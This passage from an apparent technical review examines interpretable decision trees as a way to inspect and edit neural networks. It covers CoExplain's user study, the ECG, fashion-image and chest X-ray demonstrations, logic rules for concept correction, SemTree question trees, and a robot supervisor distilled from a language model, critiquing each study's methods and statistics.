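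If they are the same people, the manual group took part before CoExplain was built and can't have been randomly assigned along with the others. They had also been asked to think aloud while editing, which takes time and could explain part of the difference between 7.18 and 3.36 minutes. Differences in recruitment or in the early editing tool could have affected the other results.

This problem mostly affects the comparison between manual editing and CoExplain, including the claims that AI help saves effort and raises accuracy from 59.8 to 69.9 percent. The comparison between CoExplain and the read-only group would still be sound if the researchers randomly assigned participants to those two groups. Thinking aloud probably doesn't explain all of the difference in editing time either, because the difference is so large. The CoExplain group also made fewer edits in fewer rounds, and it's less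 obvious why thinking aloud would change those numbers.

### Is 69.9 percent "near-optimal"?

On the original data, CoExplain's models averaged 69.9 percent accuracy, compared with 78.9 percent for the read-only networks, so they made 43 percent more errors. Chen and colleagues describe CoExplain's accuracy as near-optimal, but their own effect size for this difference is 0.81 standard deviations, which is large by the usual convention. The read-only networks might also have been more accurate with further training, because the researchers trained them for only five iterations.

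CoExplain looks better if the model has to work for both the original and guideline populations. When the two datasets are weighted equally, average accuracy is 64.2 percent for the read-only group, 65.6 percent for manual editing and 72.8 percent for CoExplain. If a model will be used on people unlike those in its training data, edits from a user who knows something about those people could improve it.

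Still, CoExplain had more information in this comparison. Its models drew on the original data through retraining and on the guideline data through the rules that participants had received, while the read-only networks learned only from the original data. A network trained on both sets of data would be a better benchmark, and if it scored much higher than 72.8 percent, "near-optimal" would be wrong for the combined populations too. Such a network can't always be trained, since an expert may know something useful about a population for which no one has collected data.

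### Would labelling cases be quicker?

A person could also correct a model by labelling cases for it to learn from. Chen and colleagues compared this with editing rules on the heart-disease task. They used the guideline tree to label cases in place of a person, and retrained a network on more and more of them. The network matched the CoExplain participants' average performance once it had labels for 148 of the 460 cases (32.17 percent). At 6.6 seconds per label, this would take a person 16.3 minutes, compared with 3.36 minutes of editing in CoExplain.

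They cite Arora, Nyberg and Rosé (2009), *Estimating Annotation Cost for Active Learning in a Multi-Annotator Environment*, for the time per label. Annotators in that study labelled film reviews and gave reasons for their labels, which is a different job from reading four medical measurements. The exact speed doesn't matter much here, because labelling 148 cases in 3.36 minutes would require a label every 1.4 seconds, which hardly anyone could keep up.

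The assumption about the number of labels is weaker. At 6.6 seconds each, labelling would be as fast as editing if about 30 labels were enough. Active learning can reduce the number needed by having people label the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. For example, a person could find a single blood-pressure threshold among 148 patients with at most eight labels, by ordering the patients by blood pressure and labelling the middle one, then the middle one of the remaining range, and so on. A tree with several thresholds would need more labels, and labelling mistakes would also raise the number. The paper doesn't mention active learning in its comparison.

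A more basic problem is that the CoExplain participants had already seen the guideline tree that the simulated labeller used to produce the labels. Participants could type in its thresholds directly, while the network had to learn them from examples. If someone has already written the knowledge down as a tree, a computer can use it to label all 460 cases without human labelling.

Labelling is most useful when people can judge cases but can't put their reasons into rules, so we can't assume they could write a good tree in only 3.36 minutes. The editing time also excludes the time participants spent learning the tool and studying the guideline rule.

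Wang and colleagues made a more realistic comparison, because people provided the labels themselves. Participants had 15 minutes with each of three systems. One learned from labelled comments using active learning, another applied keyword rules, and the third was a large language model that followed written instructions. The language model generally produced the best filters, and did so fastest, mainly because it caught more of the unwanted comments.

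Participants found labelling easiest when they had an intuitive sense of what to remove but couldn't define it, and rules easiest when they wanted to filter out particular topics or events. Keyword rules for comments are quite different from a tree with numerical thresholds, so this study doesn't show which method would work best for heart disease. It does support Chen and colleagues' point that people struggle to improve a classifier after their first attempt. This was true of all three systems, and with the language model, performance often stopped improving within five minutes.

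### Mistaken rules and accepted suggestions

A user can write a wrong or unfair rule, and CoExplain will build it into the network. Chen and colleagues argue that the user and the AI work on the same tree, so the AI can correct mistakes by learning from data, and the user can see the corrections. They acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem and that the system needs further safeguards.

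Their results give this reply some support, since models on the original data were ten points more accurate with AI help than without. But retraining can correct a rule only if the data contradict it. If a user writes an unfair rule about unmarried people that matches the usual pattern in the training data, retraining will tend to keep it.

Retraining can also weaken a correct rule. Suppose a doctor knows a cholesterol threshold that works well for women, but the training data contain only men, for whom a different threshold works better. Retraining would move the doctor's threshold towards the men's, just as it would if the doctor had made a mistake. The user has to decide whether to trust the rule or the data, and can't do so from the accuracy on the training data.

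Participants accepted 89.74 percent of the AI's edits. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions fitted the users' rules, but people would also accept most suggestions if they trusted the AI too much. One participant said, "I think the AI will just give me a better one." The interface also showed the training accuracy of both trees, which may have encouraged people to accept whichever tree scored higher. The acceptance rate would be more informative if the researchers had reported it separately for edits that helped and those that did harm on the guideline data.

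The house-price task shows how a reasonable edit could mislead a user. One participant wanted to use the age of the house, but the AI kept rejecting it, and the participant concluded, "maybe I should just follow the AI and see." The researchers had split this dataset by age, so the AI was trained only on houses on one side of the 50-year line. Age varies less within that group than across all houses, which may be why it was less useful to the AI. The participant could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about house prices in general.

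Another participant was at first puzzled that the AI didn't give age priority, but later decided that age "isn't a strong factor". The researchers present this as an example of improved understanding, but don't say which task it was. If it was heart disease, the participant learned something false, because age is one of the main risk factors. As in the earlier marital-status example, a small tree can leave out an important attribute if a correlated one provides similar information.

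At least some participants checked the AI's edits instead of deferring to it. One complained that it had dropped bathrooms and bedrooms from the house-price rule, and another thought a suggested change to the cholesterol threshold was wrong. These objections don't show whether users were good at telling which edits to reject.

### An independent test with a game-playing teammate

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, studied people who edited an AI teammate in a cooking game. The person and the AI scored points by preparing and serving soups in a shared kitchen. Each participant played four rounds in each of two kitchens. One had a barrier that forced the players to pass each other ingredients. In the other, players could work alone, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more points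 and were easier to make by working together.

The researchers randomly assigned 50 participants to five groups of ten:

| Group | Teammate | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | tree | the participant edited the tree |
| AI retraining | tree | the AI retrained for five minutes, then showed its tree |
| Reading | tree | the participant saw the unchanged tree |
| Hidden tree | same tree as in the reading group | the participant saw nothing |
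| Network | neural network | the participant saw nothing |

Unlike in CoExplain, the tree itself chose the teammate's actions, so an edit took effect exactly as written, with no conversion into a network and back. The study also set a harder test by design. An edit raised participants' scores only if it made the team better at the game, so they couldn't do well just by copying a rule from the researchers.

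In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the editing group's best and final-round scores were both significantly higher than the reading group's. The editing group also improved significantly between the first and last rounds. In the kitchen with the barrier, however, editing had no significant advantage over reading, and no group improved significantly.

The neural network was the strongest teammate overall. It did significantly better than every tree group in the kitchen with the barrier, and better than every tree group except the editing group in the other. It had also started out stronger, averaging 403 points in the first kitchen and 295 in the second in simulations before the study, compared with 315 and 171 for the trees. Some editors made up the difference, and several of them beat the network group's best score in the third and fourth rounds with the barrier. But in the optional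 kitchen, no group came near the 408 points that a simple hand-written strategy for cooperation had earned in simulation.

Like CoExplain's results, these show that letting people edit a tree can work better than only letting them read it, and that a network can still outperform the edited model on the task it was trained for. Paleja and colleagues found no improvement in scores when people could see the tree but not edit it. In CoExplain's study, seeing the tree helped the read-only group predict the AI on two of the three tasks, but predicting a model is a different skill from working well with it.

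Some of the benefit of editing in this comparison may have come from starting with such a simple teammate. Its original trees had only two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other, and participants could expand them to 16. The small size of the original trees also meant there was little to learn from reading them. With ten people in each group, the study could also have missed moderate effects.

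Editing worked better for some participants than for others. In the optional kitchen, participants who were familiar with decision trees improved more than the rest, even though most of the sample were engineering students. Usability ratings for the editor averaged 58 with a standard deviation of 28, and some participants rated it above 75 while others rated it below 35. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of participants' majors or earlier experience with AI, but their groups were also small, and before the tasks began they screened participants on whether they could read a tree.

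## Does the method work beyond small tables of named attributes?

People could edit CoExplain's trees because the attributes, such as age or living area, meant something to them. Images, signals and text don't come with such attributes. In a 28-by-28-pixel MNIST digit image, a tree might test whether pixel 312 (the fourth in the twelfth row) is brighter than 0.4. If the same digit were written slightly further to the right, that pixel would fall on a different part of the stroke. A user would have no reason to change the threshold to 0.5 or the pixel to 313.

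Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly extend to vision, audio or language. They suggest first using a detector to turn the raw input into concepts, which are attributes that people recognise, and then basing the tree's decision on those concepts alone.

The tree then explains only the second part. Suppose a rule requires three concepts, and the detector gets each one right in 95 percent of cases, independently of the others. It gets all three right in 0.95³, or about 86 percent, of cases. In the other 14 percent, the tree applies the user's rule to at least one false fact. Editing the rule can't fix these cases, and the path through the tree looks as reasonable as any other. How much the tree explains therefore depends on whether a person can check the detector.

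### Heart signals

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a series of waves. Chen and colleagues tried CoExplain on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ten-second ECGs from 18,885 patients. They used NeuroKit2, a signal-processing package, to measure the concepts, including heart rate and the duration and height of each part of the wave.

The rules came from a textbook, M. G. Khan's *Rapid ECG Interpretation*. Chen and colleagues converted its nine-step procedure into nine trees. A tree for heart rate alone, using the limits in their list of concepts, would be:

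```
heart rate > 100?
├─ yes: too fast (tachycardia)
└─ no:  heart rate < 60?
        ├─ yes: too slow (bradycardia)
        └─ no:  normal rate
```

The parser turned each tree into a network, and networks for later steps received the outputs of the earlier steps they depended on. Training adjusted all nine networks, with a penalty for departing from the textbook. Dividing the procedure this way keeps each tree small, and Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division for any model too large to edit as a single tree. They haven't tested this with users, since the ECG demonstration used the textbook in place of a person editing the rules.

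The system decided which of 21 diagnoses applied to each patient with 92.02 percent accuracy. This is weak evidence that it can identify diseases, because most patients have only a few of the 21 conditions, so most of the correct answers are "no". Suppose patients have 1.7 diagnoses each on average. If accuracy counts every answer separately, a program that always answered "no" would get an average of 19.3 of the 21 answers right for each patient, or 91.9 percent. Chen and colleagues don't report the score of such a program.

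The system's AUROC, the measure called AUC in the section on training, was 0.836. A program that always answered "no" would get 0.5, so the system did learn to tell sick patients from healthy ones. It could still raise many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and the scores of the sick and the healthy follow bell curves of equal width. With a cut-off halfway between the two averages, the system would find 38 of the 50 sick patients but also flag 233 healthy people, so about six out of seven alarms would be false.

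Chen and colleagues also give no results for the textbook trees alone or for a network trained on the raw signal, so it is unknown how much the rules contribute. The demonstration shows that the parser and the rule penalty can run on measured concepts, but not that they improve diagnosis.

The detector is fairly easy to check here, because a doctor can compare a measured interval with the trace. If NeuroKit2 mistakes noise for a wave, the tree will show a wrong interval with no sign of a problem, so the trace has to stay on the screen beside the tree.

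### Trees on a vision network's inner features

No simple formula measures whether a picture contains a sleeve or a handle, so the concepts for images usually come from a trained network. *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* (Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2025) keeps the part of the network that processes the image and replaces only the final layers with a tree. The network, LeNet-5, sorts pictures from the Fashion MNIST dataset into ten kinds of clothing and accessories. Its convolutional layers, in which each neuron responds to a limited patch of the picture, end in 400 neurons. The tree learns to predict the network's answer from the outputs of these neurons.

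Each test in the tree is a weighted sum of neuron outputs, as in a soft decision tree, but each picture takes only one branch. CART can't try every possible weighted sum, so the tree needs a different training algorithm, called tree alternating optimization (TAO). It starts with a tree of fixed shape and random weights, then works from the bottom level to the top:

1. Each leaf predicts the most common class among the pictures that reach it.
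2. At each node, TAO sends every arriving picture down both branches and checks which one leads to the right class. If only the left branch does, the picture gets the label "left". If both or neither do, the picture has no influence on this node.
3. TAO fits the node's weighted sum to these labels. A penalty on the size of the weights sets many of them to exactly zero.
4. After reaching the top, TAO starts again from the bottom and repeats until the error stops falling.

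Suppose a sneaker, a bag and a coat reach a node whose left branch leads to "sneaker" and whose right branch leads to "bag". TAO trains the node to send the sneaker left and the bag right. The coat's direction doesn't matter because both labels are wrong for it, and only a node higher up can send it toward the correct label.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán also adjusted the penalty for the number of pictures at each node. The error at a node is a sum over the pictures that reach it, so a fixed penalty has a tenth as much influence at a node with 60,000 pictures as at one with 6,000. The top node, which every picture reaches, therefore tends to keep too many weights for a person to read. Their method multiplies the penalty by the number of pictures at the node raised to a power α. Setting α to 1 gives the penalty the same influence at every node. In their best tree, which used α = 1, the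 top node combined 122 neurons. In another tree, with α = −0.25, it combined 341.

| What follows the convolutional layers | Test error | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with weighted sums, trained by TAO | 11.7% | 12 leaves, 1,298 weights |
| Tree with one neuron per test, trained by TAO | 21.8% | 4,400 nodes |
| Tree with one neuron per test, grown by CART | 23.4% | 5,567 nodes |
| The network's own final layers | about one point below the best tree | 59,134 weights |

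With one neuron per test, TAO beat CART by only 1.6 points, so most of the improvement came from letting a test combine neurons. The error rates don't show how often the best tree agrees with the network, because two models with errors of about 11 and 12 percent could disagree on anywhere from 1 to 22 percent of pictures.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán mapped each neuron's receptive field, the part of the picture that can affect its output, to find out what the neurons respond to. Adding up these fields for one node, weighted by the node's weights, shows which parts of the picture the node's test uses. One node separates sneakers from bags with only 32 neurons, concentrated at the top left, where a bag has a corner and a sneaker leaves a gap. Another separates trousers from T-shirts by the space between the legs. Separating coats from shirts takes 193 neurons.

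Two experiments suggest that the network uses the same information as the tree. The first used a single picture of an oddly shaped bag, which both models had mistaken for a shoe. Both classified it correctly once the researchers drew in the missing corner. In the second, the researchers switched off every neuron that a given tree node doesn't use, and the original network could then recognise only certain classes.

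A receptive field shows where a neuron gets its input, but not which pattern it responds to. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán say that a neuron's precise meaning is hard to determine. A user could understand "there is a corner at the top left" but would instead see 32 weights on unnamed neurons. Editing the tree can't retrain the neurons either, because gradients can't pass through the tree.

### Letting a clinician revise the rules

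In *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2023) named such detectors and let a clinician change the tree. Their network detected pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. Its last convolutional layer had 512 kernels, pattern detectors that the network applies across the whole image. The extraction software counted a kernel as "on" for an image if its total response was above its average for the training images, then grew a tree from these yes-or-no attributes.

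A second network located nine regions of the chest. A kernel was named after a region if the part of the image that activated it mostly overlapped that region in more than 70 percent of the training images. Only 99 of the 512 kernels got a usable name.

The extracted tree used five kernels. Two corresponded to the right collarbone and one to no particular region. The clinician replaced these three with kernels for the left and right hilar regions, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs. The revised tree then labelled the images for a new student network.

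| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network | 96.2% |
| Extracted tree | 94.5% |
| Tree revised by the clinician | 94.8% |
| Student network | 93.8% |

A version of the student with four kernels in its last convolutional layer had almost 90 percent fewer trainable weights and performed about as well.

The last two figures in the table come from different images. The revised tree's 94.8 percent is its accuracy on the 400 training images, while the student's 93.8 percent is for 75 correct answers on 80 validation images, with a 95 percent interval from about 86 to 97 percent. The two trees differ in accuracy by about one training image, so the revision did no visible harm, but these results can't show that it helped. Any benefit would be more likely to appear on X-rays from elsewhere, where an accidental pattern near the collarbone might no longer hold. Ngan and colleagues had not yet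 run such a test.

The kernels' names are also less certain than they look. Ngan and colleagues point out that effusion typically shows in the lower lungs, but when they kept only the kernels for the collarbones and the lower corners of the lungs, accuracy fell to 54.8 percent, close to guessing. A kernel can cover the right region and still miss the medical sign there. For some kernels, they had better evidence than location. For example, the heart-outline kernel's response varied with the texture of that region, which fits the way fluid blurs the heart's border.

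The student learned only the revised tree's answers, so it could have learned to give them from the collarbones instead of the hilar regions. CoExplain's parser, by contrast, copies the user's tests into the network's weights. Extracting a new tree from the student would show whether it follows the clinician's reasoning.

### Adding logical rules about concepts

A user can also define a concept by collecting examples of it. In *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez took 150 images of a concept, such as stripes, and 150 without it. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations of one layer, to tell the two sets apart. The probe's output, between 0 and 1, is treated as the degree to which "this image contains stripes" is true. Rules can then combine several concepts with the kind of graded logic that CoExplain's parser uses.

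They applied this to GoogLeNet, a network that recognises everyday objects and animals. Across 3,000 images, the network satisfied the rule "a horse-like animal with stripes is a zebra" to a degree of 0.98, so it labelled a picture of a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra. The researchers added a rule that a striped, horse-like animal is not a zebra unless it is black and white. After five rounds of retraining, the network satisfied this rule to a degree of 0.94, up from 0.09, and its zebra score for the quagga was only 0.08.

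A network can satisfy a rule without learning what the user meant. One common formula for the truth of "if A, then not Z" is 1 − A × Z, where Z here is the zebra score. If A and Z are both 0.95, the rule scores 0.10. Training can raise this to 0.94 by lowering Z to 0.06, which is what the user wants. But lowering A to 0.06 raises the rule's score just as much, and the network would then treat the brown animal as black and white and still classify it as a zebra. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. It didn't happen with the quagga, since the zebra score fell and the combined score for "horse-like" and "striped" stayed at 0.97. A single picture can't rule out shortcuts elsewhere, and Wagner and d'Avila Garcez give no accuracy figures for GoogLeNet's other classes after retraining.

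They also summarise an earlier study of fairness on data about income, credit risk and repeat offending. A standard explanation method revealed possible unequal treatment of men and women. The researchers then sorted people into risk classes and added a rule that men and women in the same class should get the same prediction. They report that the networks met fairness criteria and were as accurate as the best existing methods, but the summary gives no figures. When truth values are averaged, such a rule compares groups, so it can hold even if two similar people get different predictions. These datasets were also tables with named attributes, so the result supports training with logical rules but not the detection of concepts in images.

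### Trees whose tests are questions in words

A model can detect a concept in text from a written description of it, without a collection of examples. *SemTree* (Gao, Ding and Sun, 2026) builds trees in which each node holds a question, such as "Does the scenario confirm a required condition?", with criteria for the answers "yes", "no" and "unknown". A model called the judge reads the case and answers the question, and the answer determines the branch. *SemTree* grows the tree much as CART does, using information gain, but the attributes are the judge's answers. The leaves come from the true labels, so the tree makes its own decisions instead of imitating the judge's.

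The main test used ShARC, a dataset in which a user asks whether an official rule applies to them. The possible decisions are "yes", "no", "irrelevant" and "more information needed".

| Method | Accuracy on 8,276 cases |
|---|---|
| Asking the judge for the decision directly | 68.23% |
| Tree grown on a different judge's answers | 47.87% |
| Tree grown on this judge's answers, 12 questions available | 64.39% |
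| The same, after adding questions written in response to errors | 67.70% |

The final tree needed about three questions per case and was nearly as accurate as asking directly. The software had fitted the tree to 5,243 labelled cases, which helped its accuracy. Both methods were wrong about a third of the time.

The 47.87 percent shows how much the decision still depends on the judge. On one question, the first judge answered "yes" in 199 of 5,243 cases and never answered "unknown". The second answered "yes" 2,156 times and "unknown" 1,244 times, so in practice the two models were applying different tests to the same wording. Anyone who updates the model that answers a tree's questions has to grow the tree again, even if all the questions still look right.

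In one example from Gao and colleagues, the rule is that people new to tax credits must order a claim form, and the user has said only where they live. The judge answers "unknown" when asked whether a required condition holds, "yes" when asked whether the question is on topic, and "unknown" when asked whether the user fails the condition. The tree's decision is that more information is needed. The path is easy to follow, but the third question doesn't affect the result, because all three of its possible answers lead to the same decision. Gao and colleagues found two such questions in the tree, which the judge had to answer in 1,786 test cases. A reviewer could delete both without changing any prediction.

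A reviewer can repair the tree at individual nodes. For example, a rule for online shops bans claims that a product makes people taller, unless the claim concerns children. When the judge applied the whole rule in one question, it wrongly flagged 24 of 65 listings. Splitting the rule into one question about the claim and another about the exemption reduced the false flags to 5, but the tree missed three violations that the single question had caught. In one of them, the judge decided, with a probability of 0.51, that an advertisement for seaweed calcium was about children, though it mentioned none. A reviewer can correct that answer, rerun the tree and save the correction as training data for the judge.

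On a larger task, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types, repairs raised accuracy from 82.04 to 86.16 percent. About two thirds of the gain came from automatically choosing a better cut-off for the judge's scores. The rest came after the researchers reworded 14 questions and retrained the judge on 83 corrected answers.

Language models can edit trees too. Gao and colleagues trained one to revise a tree's questions and branches. It raised accuracy on 349 development cases from 64.47 percent to 73.35 percent in one session and 70.20 percent in another. Chen and colleagues asked a language model to improve an income tree, but the new tree used two names for weekly working hours, which a parser might treat as two attributes. Such edits may make a tree more accurate, but they align the model with a user's rules only if the user reads the new tree and agrees with it.

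### Distilling a language model's decisions for a robot

SemTree needs a model to answer questions every time the tree runs, but *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) uses a language model mainly during training. The paper uses a simulated warehouse robot whose controller gets stuck when something blocks its planned route. Every two seconds, a supervisor receives a report on the situation and chooses to plan a new route, wait, turn, resume the old route, call a human or do nothing.

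The tree handles any situation for which it has a trusted rule, and the language model GPT-6 Luna handles the rest. Each answer from the model becomes a rule that starts with only a few conditions. If the model later gives a different answer in a situation that the rule covers, the software adds a condition that separates the two situations. A rule becomes trusted once the model has confirmed it in two separate runs. As with DAgger, the training cases are situations that the robot gets into.

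After each run, the simulator replays it with one of the supervisor's actions removed. These replays exposed a bad rule from the model, which was to wait whenever a pedestrian was moving ahead. The rule had looked successful because the robot nearly always got going again afterwards, but the replays showed that the robot would usually have arrived just as soon or sooner without waiting. The software withdraws a rule after ten replay results if it was almost never necessary, and it withdrew this one during the sixth run.

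Ceder and colleagues then tested the finished trees on 20 new layouts, without the language model. A run counted as correct if the robot reached its goal or called a human when no route existed.

| Supervisor | Layouts handled correctly, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | 18 |
| Language model, asked every time | 16.3 (average of three runs) |
| Learned tree, no language model | 18.3 (average of three trees) |

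The tree may have done better than its teacher, the language model, partly because its decisions took effect almost immediately, while the model's took effect about a second and a half after the report. Learning from 200 layouts took only 73 to 81 calls to the model, and the trees ended up with about 30 rules. But only 41 percent of the tree's interventions during learning were necessary, compared with 67 percent for the hand-written rules, so a rule that is easy to read and has a good record can still be unnecessary.

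The tree is readable largely because Ceder and colleagues had already designed the report, the list of possible actions and the thresholds. The language model's instructions also described each type of failure and when each action was appropriate, which makes it less surprising that the tree scored similarly to the hand-written rules. The report used the simulator's true map to check whether the route was blocked. A real robot would have to work this out from its sensors, a difficult and possibly opaque step that the experiment leaves out. Ceder and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real robot.

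### From one decision to a general-purpose model

The robot's tree replaces GPT-6 Luna for one decision with six possible answers. It doesn't show how the model writes code or gives medical advice. Each of the other systems in this section is just as narrow, covering a fixed list of heart conditions, ten types of clothing, one lung disease, or a few possible answers to a question about a rule.

A general-purpose language model can produce any text, so there is no list of classes to put in the leaves. To distill it, someone must first pick a decision, such as whether the model refuses a request, then choose the concepts and collect a sample of requests. Even a tree that matched the model's refusals perfectly would not describe what the model writes when it doesn't refuse. Rewriting the tree would change the model's behaviour only if the tree controlled the refusals or the developers retrained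 the model on it. Retraining could also affect abilities that the tree doesn't describe.

Building a separate tree for each important decision would extend the coverage, but only to decisions someone thought to list. None of these studies tests such a collection of trees on a general-purpose model. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez propose repeated extraction and correction as a general approach to alignment, but leave its use on large language models to future research.
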